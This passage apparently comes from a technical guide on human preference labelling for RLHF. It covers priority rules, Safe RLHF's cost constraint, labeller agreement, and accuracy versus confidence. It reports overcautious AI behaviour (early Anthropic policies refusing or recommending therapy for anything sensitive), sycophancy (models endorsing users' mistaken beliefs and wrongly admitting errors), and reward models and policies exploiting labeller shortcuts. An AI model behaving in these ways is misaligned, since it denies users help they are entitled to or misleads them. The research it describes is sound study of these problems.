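| Cautious or refusal | Cautious | Cautious |

The two labellers disagree on two of the three comparisons, although both noticed the same error. If half of a project's labellers follow each rule, they split evenly on both pairs that include the full answer and agree on the third. No set of scores can reproduce that pattern. If these were the only data, the Bradley–Terry loss would be lowest with scores of about 0.75 for the cautious answer, 0 for the full answer and −0.75 for the refusal. The reward model would then predict that 68% of labellers prefer the cautious answer to the full one, when only half do. Collecting more labels from the same mix of labellers wouldn't correct this.

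### InstructGPT's reversal

OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they ranked responses for training. For the same project's final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, that was what the team really cared about.

The evaluation rule had an exception for cases that met all three of these conditions: one response was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes domain such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. In those cases, labellers were to rank the more helpful response higher. Under this exception, the full answer about the padlock ranks above the refusal. It also ranks above the cautious answer if the labeller thinks a method is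 "much" more helpful than a referral to a locksmith. If the user had asked about a dose of medicine, the exception would not apply, and an equally small error would count against the full answer.

When two responses were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labellers had to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user. If the task didn't make clear which one that was, they had to mark a tie.

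Putting harmlessness first in training would have required teaching the model to refuse some requests. OpenAI postponed this because it involved difficult design decisions. Risk varies between applications, so the team thought developers would probably want to configure what a model refuses when they use it. The team also worried that a model trained to refuse some requests might refuse innocuous ones too.

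As a result, InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when that could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps its greatest limitation. When they instructed it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Yet labellers who followed the evaluation rule preferred it to GPT-3 by a wide margin, probably because the criteria seldom conflicted. Labellers marked only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content, and on an ordinary prompt the most helpful response is often truthful and harmless too. A high overall win rate is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles requests where the order of priorities matters.

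Rewarding caution can also make responses less helpful. Someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The response began with a claim that nobody could predict this accurately, then listed factors such as the cannonball's size, weight and density, and only then suggested that the pumpkin might break. The team suspected that the model hedged like this partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

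### Anthropic's separate datasets

Anthropic's separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness initially contained 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models mainly on one criterion and tested them on the other, the models did much worse than the roughly 50% accuracy expected by chance. Training on one criterion had therefore taught them to prefer responses that were often wrong on the other. For example, the more helpful response to a request for help with a bank robbery is usually the more harmful one.

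Reward models trained on both datasets learned to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger models did better on both criteria, and their performance depended less on the ratio of the two datasets. A reward model scores a response together with its prompt, so in principle it can learn which requests call for a refusal.

The conflict returned when the team trained policies. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and trained too little for helpfulness. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and recognising a harmful request is easier to learn than being useful. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached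 the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still within the normal range.

Anthropic's researchers partly solved this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, so they were still setting the balance between the criteria. They wanted the model to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, a skill they called "hostage negotiation". But their data contained few examples because crowdworkers had always continued the conversation from the more harmful response.

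Honesty shared a dataset with helpfulness, so those two criteria could still conflict. In one test item, a user asks how American presidential elections work. The two responses are an admission of ignorance that suggests Google and a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. Anthropic marked the admission as the better response, but the reward model strongly preferred the explanation. It made two other confident errors of the same kind on the test.

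The reward model had trained only on text from models, but people had written both responses, which may explain some of the failure. The answer key also depends on a priority rule. A labeller who put helpfulness first could defend choosing a mostly correct explanation over none.

### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and safety separately on the same prompts and responses. The crowdworkers first marked each response safe or unsafe, with "safe" meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", a complete and well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness.

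The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model, C, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. For a pair in which w is the more harmful response and l the less harmful one, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(C_w − C_l) − ln σ(s_w C_w) − ln σ(s_l C_l),

where s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. The safety labels thus supply the natural zero that an ordinary reward model lacks. A cost model trained on data from the whole project put about 86% of test responses on the correct side.

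The developer then trains the policy to solve

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's response and E is the average over both. The developer chooses d, and a larger d demands a lower average cost. Some later papers, including *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), write the limit as E[C(x, y)] ≤ d instead, so that a larger d is more lenient.

Standard reinforcement learning maximises a single quantity and can't enforce a limit directly. Dai and colleagues therefore use the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight:

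min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of −E[R(x, y)] + λ(E[C(x, y)] + d).

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and λ for the weight on harm. Training alternates between updating the policy to increase R − λC and adjusting λ, raising it if the average cost is over the limit and lowering it if the cost is under.

Suppose a detailed but risky answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, while a refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1. With λ = 0.5, the answer is worth 2.5 and the refusal 1.0. With λ = 2, the values swap. The refusal is worth more once λ exceeds 1.25, so whether the policy learns to answer or refuse depends on how much harm its other responses have been causing.

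Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this on Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Starting in the second round, they added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model. On their own evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers marked harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model above the original by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

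The simpler alternative is to fix the weight in advance and train on R − νC throughout. Dai and colleagues tried seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low values improved one criterion but worsened the other, and even the moderate values, 1 and 2, gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the human ratings. Dai and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example of training separate models for different qualities and setting the weights between them by hand.

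The limit in Safe RLHF applies only to the average cost. If three responses have a cost of −2 and a fourth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.25, which satisfies the limit when d is 0 even though one response in four is clearly unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and replaces the average constraint with one that should hold with high probability.

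*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text. In principle, developers could then adjust the balance for each application, which is close to what OpenAI wanted for refusals in 2022.

### The price of separate labels

With four responses to a prompt, one overall ranking yields six comparisons. Safe RLHF's labellers produce two rankings, or 12 comparisons, plus four safety labels, each covering 14 categories. They can read the responses once for all of these judgements, so the work need not double, but it does increase. With Anthropic's method, labellers make only one judgement per pair, but the comparisons are divided between the criteria. Splitting a thousand comparisons evenly would leave 500 for each criterion, a substantial reduction for anyone hoping to manage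 with a few hundred or a few thousand.

Separate labels for helpfulness and safety seem to be more consistent than a single overall preference. In Safe RLHF, labellers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when Dai and colleagues had the first round's responses labelled again with an overall preference. Researchers who inspected a tenth of the work approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. A policy trained on the overall preferences became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

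Separate labels are useful only if people can judge one criterion without being swayed by the other. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the labelling scheme, found no significant correlation between its helpfulness scores and the safety labels, which is some evidence that people can do this.

Separate labels also let the developer, rather than each labeller, decide how much risk a useful answer can justify. Labellers who give one overall ranking make that decision prompt by prompt, so it varies with who judged which prompt. The developer instead sets ν or d, and can change the balance without paying for new labels.

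InstructGPT's evaluation rule let labellers take account of context, so they could treat the same small flaw differently in a story and in legal advice. Safe RLHF instead sets one limit, d, on the average cost over all prompts. This limit is hard to interpret because it is measured in the cost model's own units, so a developer can't tell from it what share of responses will be harmful.

This separation does not settle every conflict either. Dai and colleagues did not train a separate model for accuracy, so a labeller judging the padlock responses for helpfulness would still have to decide how much weight to give the bad advice about turning the lock.

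### What existing datasets reward

Many developers train on comparisons that someone else collected, and the rule for which criterion takes priority may not be written down. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such rules from seven datasets. They converted both responses in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then took the difference between the lists. For each dataset, they used a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder to break these differences into 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair.

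A language model described each feature in words, such as "refuses user's request", based on five pairs in which the feature was strong. The researchers checked each description on 300 other pairs and dropped those that did not match the feature reliably. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, after controlling for length.

| Source of the choices | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
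|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
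| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a public website where people enter a prompt and vote for one of two models' responses. PRISM is a research dataset whose participants were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects. The Reddit figures come from votes on comments that people wrote.

The largest effect that Movva and colleagues found on LMArena was that users voted against refusals. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had correctly refused a toxic request, and users overwhelmingly chose the other response, which was often unsafe. In some pairs where the feature was weaker, the refusal may have been needless and deserved to lose.

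Anthropic's data shows the opposite preference, but its crowdworkers answered a different question, so their values didn't necessarily differ from those of LMArena's voters. Anthropic asked the people who were trying to provoke its models which response was more harmful, then treated the other as preferred. LMArena's voters chose the response they liked, and those who had asked for something toxic presumably wanted to get it.

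The users and their prompts also differed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined conversations in which users make claims and found more invalid claims in the Chatbot Arena data than in Anthropic's. A third dataset, Community Alignment, contained relatively more claims about morality and relationships.

A developer who combines such datasets may therefore be mixing priority rules, as in the padlock example. Training on a single dataset also carries a risk. Anthropic's labellers disliked uncertain responses, and Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on their choices might learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, even where it is warranted.

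The method finds correlations, so it can't establish that a feature caused anyone's choice. On average across datasets, the features achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance at predicting choices, but only 30% on Anthropic's data. Because the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, the results can't show how often people choose a pleasing falsehood over the truth.

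Movva and colleagues tested how votes against refusals affect a reward model by training one on the LMArena data. The model picked the best response 8.9% of the time in the safety part of RewardBench 2, a standard test on which guessing would score 25%. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, its score rose to 46.2%. Its results on other abilities, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

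The same 1,000 reversals changed LMArena's ranking of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50.

A thousand well-chosen labels greatly changed how a reward model scored refusals, which is encouraging evidence that a few comparisons can be enough to change a narrow behaviour. But those labels corrected a much larger dataset, drawn from two releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 votes, and the reward model learned everything else from the rest of that dataset. Even after the correction, it failed to pick the best response on more than half of the safety questions.

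## How often do labellers agree, and what does disagreement mean?

Labellers who follow the same priority rule still often choose different responses. Developers measure this with the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people make the same choice. The rate means little unless it is compared with the rate that guessing would produce. Two people choosing at random agree half the time when there are two responses and a quarter of the time when there are four.

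In an early OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to pick the happiest of four continuations of a book passage, or the best of four summaries of a Reddit post. The next year, Stiennon and colleagues showed labellers two Reddit summaries at a time. InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant followed in 2022.

| Task | Chance | Two labellers | Labeller and researcher | Two researchers |
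|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiest continuation, 2019 | 25% | 38% | 44% | 62% |
| Best Reddit summary, 2019 | 25% | 46% | 38% | 61% |
| Better Reddit summary, 2020 | 50% | 72% | 77% | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 50% | 72.6% | – | – |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | 50% | – | 63% | – |

The 2019 figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labellers, but the appendix gives them as the agreement between pairs of labellers. In the 2020 row, the 72% covers the training data, while the other two figures cover only summaries from one model. InstructGPT's labellers could declare ties, so chance agreement is 50% only for comparisons without ties.

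Tasks with different chance levels can be compared by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. On this scale, agreement between two researchers was about the same in both studies, at 0.49 and 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020, while labellers' agreement with researchers rose from 0.25 and 0.17 in 2019 to 0.54 in 2020. The comparison is rough, because choosing the best of four isn't the same task as choosing the better of two, but the labellers seem to have changed much more than the difficulty of the work did.

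Anthropic's 63% agreement rate comes to 0.26 on the same scale, which Bai and colleagues call poor. They had checked how well crowdworkers wrote rather than selecting them for agreement, on the theory that people who held interesting conversations would also judge well. They also hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as cost-effective as a smaller one with more checking.

Agreement also depends on which responses people compare. In the 2020 study, it ranged from about 65% when the least proficient labellers compared two summaries from the same trained policy to about 85% when the most proficient compared a model's summary with a person's. On-policy data contains many pairs from the same policy, which are harder to judge, so its labels may be less reliable than those in a dataset of responses from very different models.

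### What OpenAI changed after 2019

In 2019 OpenAI gave the labelling to Scale AI, a data company, with short instructions and about 100 examples. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labellers, used questions that several of them agreed on as hidden tests for a larger pool of freelancers, and dropped those who did badly. But OpenAI was retraining its reward model on new labels while the policy trained, so Scale had to return answers quickly. By the time Scale identified a poor labeller, OpenAI might already have trained the reward model on that person's labels.

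Some labellers took a shortcut by favouring summaries that copied text from the post. OpenAI had told them to penalise inaccurate summaries but had not mentioned copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and checking for copied text is much faster than checking facts. The policies learned to copy whole sentences, and labellers preferred the results to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that labellers had been judging something other than the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

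The agreement rates may show the same problem. If labellers were simply less careful than researchers, two labellers would agree less often than a labeller and a researcher. That was true for the happy continuations (38% against 44%), but on the summaries two labellers agreed more often (46% against 38%). A habit that labellers share and researchers don't would produce this reversal. The reversal could also be chance, given margins of error of two and five points.

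For the 2020 study, OpenAI sent labellers work in large batches between rounds of training, which left time to check it. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then talked through disagreements with a few labellers before drafting instructions. New labellers did a paid trial in which, for some pairs, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with its researchers often enough. Before reading a post, labellers also wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the original.

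The team monitored labellers throughout the project and dismissed the weakest performers. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could compare labellers and show them where they had differed. Most batches also repeated a standard comparison between an early model's summaries and human ones, to detect drift in labellers' standards. The results stayed roughly constant. Labellers could ask questions in a chat room, at office hours or on video calls.

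Because OpenAI made these changes together, the study can't show which of them mattered. Selection explains part of the rise, since OpenAI kept labellers who agreed with its researchers. It may also explain why labellers agreed with researchers more often (77%) than researchers agreed with one another (73%), although the margins of error overlap. The 77% agreement shows that labellers had learned to choose as OpenAI's researchers would, so they would also have learned any blind spots the researchers had.

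### InstructGPT's screening test

OpenAI tested applicants before they labelled any training data for InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the company wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting potentially harmful responses. Applicants flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several responses to real prompts, and OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its researchers on each task. They also answered some delicate prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The pass marks were roughly 75% agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but the final selection was subjective.

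The labellers who passed OpenAI's test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired labellers from the same suppliers without testing them, to see whether people who had produced no training data would like the models too. These untested labellers agreed 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign that the test raised agreement. It may still have improved the labels, because a labeller who notices a subtle insult is more accurate but will disagree with colleagues who miss it.

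Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers outside their training data, compared with 72.4% for labellers in it. Individual tastes therefore made little difference to the predictions, at least among labellers one company had hired and instructed.

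### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and each labeller finds it with probability a, independently of the others. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = a² + (1 − a)².

For the 72% agreement in the 2020 study, the solution is a = (1 + √0.44)/2, or about 0.83. Each labeller would then be wrong on about one comparison in six. If three people judge the same pair, their majority is right when at least two of them are:

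P(majority right) = a³ + 3a²(1 − a) ≈ 0.92.

Results from Stiennon and colleagues, whose researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, provide a test of this. By the same formula, each researcher is right about 84% of the time. A majority that is right 92% of the time should then agree with a researcher on 0.92 × 0.84 + 0.08 × 0.16 of comparisons, or about 79%. The majority actually agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for single labellers.

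In a set of 500 comparisons, taking the majority vote of three labellers would reduce the expected number of wrong labels from about 84 to about 38, but the developer would have to pay for 1,500 judgements. The same money would buy single labels for 1,500 different comparisons, of which about 250 would be wrong. Stiennon and colleagues usually chose to collect single labels for more comparisons.

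The formula also implies that a reward model can match a labeller's choices more often than two labellers agree with each other. InstructGPT's reward models predicted their own labellers' choices about as often as two labellers agreed. A model that always found the right answer would match a labeller's choice about 84% of the time, because only the labeller would be making errors.

The weakest of the assumptions behind these estimates is that every comparison is equally hard. Suppose instead that 44% of pairs have a winner everybody sees, and the other 56% are so close that people choose at random. Two labellers would still agree 72% of the time (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.5), but voting wouldn't help, because votes on the close pairs would be random. The observed rise to 77% rules out this extreme case. A less extreme mix of easy and hard pairs could explain why the figure fell short of 79%, though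 a gap that small could also be due to chance.

Errors may not be independent either. Collecting more labels averages out random errors, called label noise, but not systematic bias, in which errors lean the same way. Systematic bias also raises the agreement rate. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, and Bai and colleagues had not expected them to check many facts. If all three voters like links, a majority vote won't correct the bias, and a developer can't detect it from the agreement rate. The equation for 72% also has a second solution, a = 0.17, which describes labellers who are wrong five times out of six.

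### The same person, three days later

Asking the same person twice helps separate noise from differences between people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared two responses to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to facts about their lives and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

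When labellers judged the same pair of responses again, they preferred the same one 68.0% of the time. If they had first called a response "much better", they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%). If they had called it "slightly better", they chose it again in 17 of 29 (58.6%). A switch to "about the same" counted as a change.

Differences in values between people can't explain these changes, because each person was judging answers to their own question. If participants had stable preferences and reported them with probability a each time, the formula gives a = 0.80, close to the 0.83 for OpenAI's labellers. So much of the disagreement between people could arise because each person's judgements are inconsistent, although the two tasks were very different.

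Even if all 75 judgements were independent, however, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 11 points, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. The project still dropped the slight preferences and trained and tested its reward model on 291 clear ones. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had similarly left out every comparison with the weakest available preference. Dropping weak preferences removes some noise, but also most of the evidence about which responses are nearly equal.

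### Carelessness, criteria and values

Two labellers may disagree because one was careless, they understood the criteria differently, or they value different things. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn to predict. It adds that causes interact, as when an ambiguous sentence means different things to members of different groups.

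Repeating questions can expose careless labelling, and labellers who discuss their answers may find that they were using different criteria. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of summary comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% after discussing them. Some may have deferred to a confident colleague, but much of the original disagreement can't have come from settled differences in values. Better questions can also raise agreement. In Safe RLHF, labellers agreed more when Dai and colleagues asked about helpfulness and safety separately, which suggests that they had weighed the two differently when a single question covered both.

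Agreement can be low even on a single criterion when that criterion involves values. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 people rate how well 900 responses supported the user's control over their own decisions, with about five ratings per response. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a typical rater scored 0.320 against the average of the others, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.583 against the human average. We can't infer from o3's higher score why the raters differed, because averaging smooths out both careless ratings and sincere differences.

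In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked directly at why labellers disagree. They used two datasets, MultiPref, with four labellers for each of 10,000 pairs, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, with three to five for each of 12,000. HelpSteer2's labellers rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the differences between ratings into preferences. They called a pair diverging if labellers favoured different responses and at least one felt strongly. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

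The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair could belong to several.

| Apparent cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
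| Taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | A harder or easier account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list acceptable ways to hit a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Two kinds of refusal | An apology or a correction of the premise | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A false claim that some labellers may have missed | 14% | 24% |

The other two categories each covered no more than 5% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than labellers' mistakes.

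The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Almost any two responses differ in length, so the researchers could attribute a disagreement to length even when a labeller wasn't paying attention. They had to infer the labellers' motives from the texts, and they agreed only moderately with one another. The number of diverging pairs doesn't establish the conclusion either. If four labellers each found a right answer 83% of the time, chance errors alone would split them on 52% of pairs, which is more than the 39% in MultiPref. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because MultiPref allowed ties and the 39% excludes disagreements in which nobody felt strongly. The categories do show, however, that many pairs have no right answer that more careful labelling could find, as with the request for a poetic recipe, which doesn't determine which poem is better.

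### Unstable judgements of harm

Some labels may record no preference at all. In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on survey research going back to the 1960s. The political scientist Philip Converse found then that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. *Position* calls such responses non-attitudes and distinguishes them from preferences that people construct on the spot, responses caused by a confusing task, and genuine preferences, which should survive repetition and rewording.

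In PRISM, the dataset of conversations on contentious subjects, participants scored responses out of 100, and some scored the same one more than once. In about 80% of 683 near-identical pairs, the same person's scores were less than 15 points apart. However, one participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same routine greeting in reply to "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 large discrepancies on identical material and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

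In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, also out of 100. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words, and in 16.7% of cases a participant's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One participant rated one wording of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and the other at 0.

The errors were also skewed in one direction. Participants who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent participants reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistency were only label noise, the average rating should have stayed about the same.

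This does not establish that the new verdicts were better. The link between consistency and severity may be partly arithmetical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. People may also be less consistent when they rate harm numerically, as they did here, than when they choose between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two concrete responses can be more direct, and that people probably have stable preferences in many comparisons where the difference in quality is clear. They leave open how common the problem is in practice and whether filtering or reweighting labels would improve a reward model.

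Their results make carelessness a less satisfying explanation. Inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks, and demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of who was inconsistent, so a simple screening test would not have removed the inconsistencies. Consistency checks also miss differences in how labellers interpret the criteria. If one labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass a repeat test and still disagree with each other.

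### Filter disagreement or model it?

Researchers usually discard examples on which labellers disagree. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, built a test for reward models from items that three doctoral students had each labelled, and discarded 15% for conflicting preferences. That is sensible for a test, which needs an answer key. NVIDIA also left out examples with high disagreement from its original release of HelpSteer2, but this is harder to defend in training data. Users will still send the policy contested requests, and the reward model will have learned little about them. Filtering could still make a reward model more accurate overall, but when OpenAI tried it in 2020, it generally didn't.

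Other developers keep the contested pairs and train on the majority's choice. Zhang and colleagues found that this makes reward models score contested responses too far apart. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's average ratings, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when labellers agreed on a winner. The gap was still 1.34 points when labellers strongly preferred opposite responses, but 0.86 when most had called a tie. A policy trained on such scores would learn to favour one side's preference almost as strongly as if labellers had agreed.

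An alternative is a distributional reward model, which learns from every individual label and predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that people are likely to disagree. This model beat ordinary reward models by 0.16 on AUROC at telling pairs that labellers disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Guessing scores 0.5 on AUROC, and perfect separation scores 1. When the predicted range is wide, a developer could have the policy ask what the user meant, or apply a consistent rule on refusals.

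Modelling disagreement risks treating noise as a point of view. If someone scores the same greeting 10 and then 100, a model that represents both scores has learned nothing about human values. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want developers to check that preferences are stable before modelling how they differ. That order makes sense because developers can filter out judgements that people can't repeat, but would lose real information by removing those that people repeat and defend. Disagreements over what a criterion means need neither filtering nor modelling if the developer can rewrite the instructions.

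A dataset with one label per pair can't distinguish these cases, and small datasets are often built that way to cover as many prompts as possible. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items. For a set of 500 comparisons, 50 repeats by the same labellers and 50 by different ones would add a fifth to the labelling cost. With 50 repeats, an agreement rate of 72% has a margin of error of about 12 points. That is precise enough to reveal labellers who are close to guessing, but not to show whether a change in the instructions has helped.

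## Can labellers tell which response is accurate?

Suppose a user asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. One response gives the date as 14 June 1934 and adds a sentence about the crowds. The other gives it as probably 1932, which is right. A labeller can see which response is clearer or more polite just by reading, but has to know the answer or look it up to judge which is accurate.

Labellers who do neither still have to choose, so they will tend to rely on what they can see. An exact date and a confident tone suggest knowledge, while length and neat headings suggest effort. Readers also have no reason to check a response that matches what they already believe. These cues have some value, because people who know a subject often write about it with more confidence and detail. But a language model can write confidently and at length about anything, including things it has made up.

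### How a reward model learns the stand-in

In a hypothetical dataset, every pair has one accurate and one inaccurate response, and one of the two sounds more confident. Labellers spot the error in 30% of pairs and then choose the accurate response. In the other 70%, they choose the more confident response nine times out of ten.

When the accurate response is also the more confident one, labellers choose it 93% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9). When the inaccurate response is more confident, they choose the accurate one only 37% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1). If the reward model gives a points for accuracy and c points for confidence, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when

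a + c = ln(0.93/0.07) = 2.59 and a − c = ln(0.37/0.63) = −0.53,

so a = 1.03 and c = 1.56. Confidence earns about half as much again as accuracy. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, 65% of the labels favour the accurate response, so the data looks informative. Yet the reward model gives a confident falsehood a higher score than a hesitant truth, and will do so unless labellers spot the error in more than 44% of pairs.

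This example makes the reward model's task easier by assuming that the network can recognise accuracy. A network can detect tone from the text alone, but one that hasn't learned when the bridge opened can't learn from the first example that the accurate answer won, only that an answer in a particular style did.

### Confidence hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much factual errors affect people's overall judgements. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. One group of labellers marked each text for ten kinds of error. A separate group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material had much less effect, either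 because labellers cared less about them or didn't notice them.

Labellers still sometimes misjudged accuracy when asked about it directly. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some responses written for a different prompt. Labellers marked these as less factual, even though they were no more likely than others to contain false statements and the instructions said to judge facts in absolute terms. The researchers suspect that people first form a general impression of a response, which then influences their answers to specific questions.

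In a second experiment, the team used hidden instructions to vary the style of 1,500 responses. Some told the model to be authoritative and persuasive, and others told it to be cautious and uncertain, as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

Labellers missed factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They also thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. The researchers also found fewer factual errors in responses written in complex language, but labellers' estimates hardly changed with complexity.

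Responses that sounded more assertive tended to get higher ratings for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68), though this can't show which caused the other. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on many human comparisons, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness, but it comes from one model, which differed from the others in many other ways.

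### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's mistaken belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

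To see whether human comparisons encouraged this, the team had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model using those features predicted which response labellers had preferred in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same dataset. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though labellers also favoured more truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

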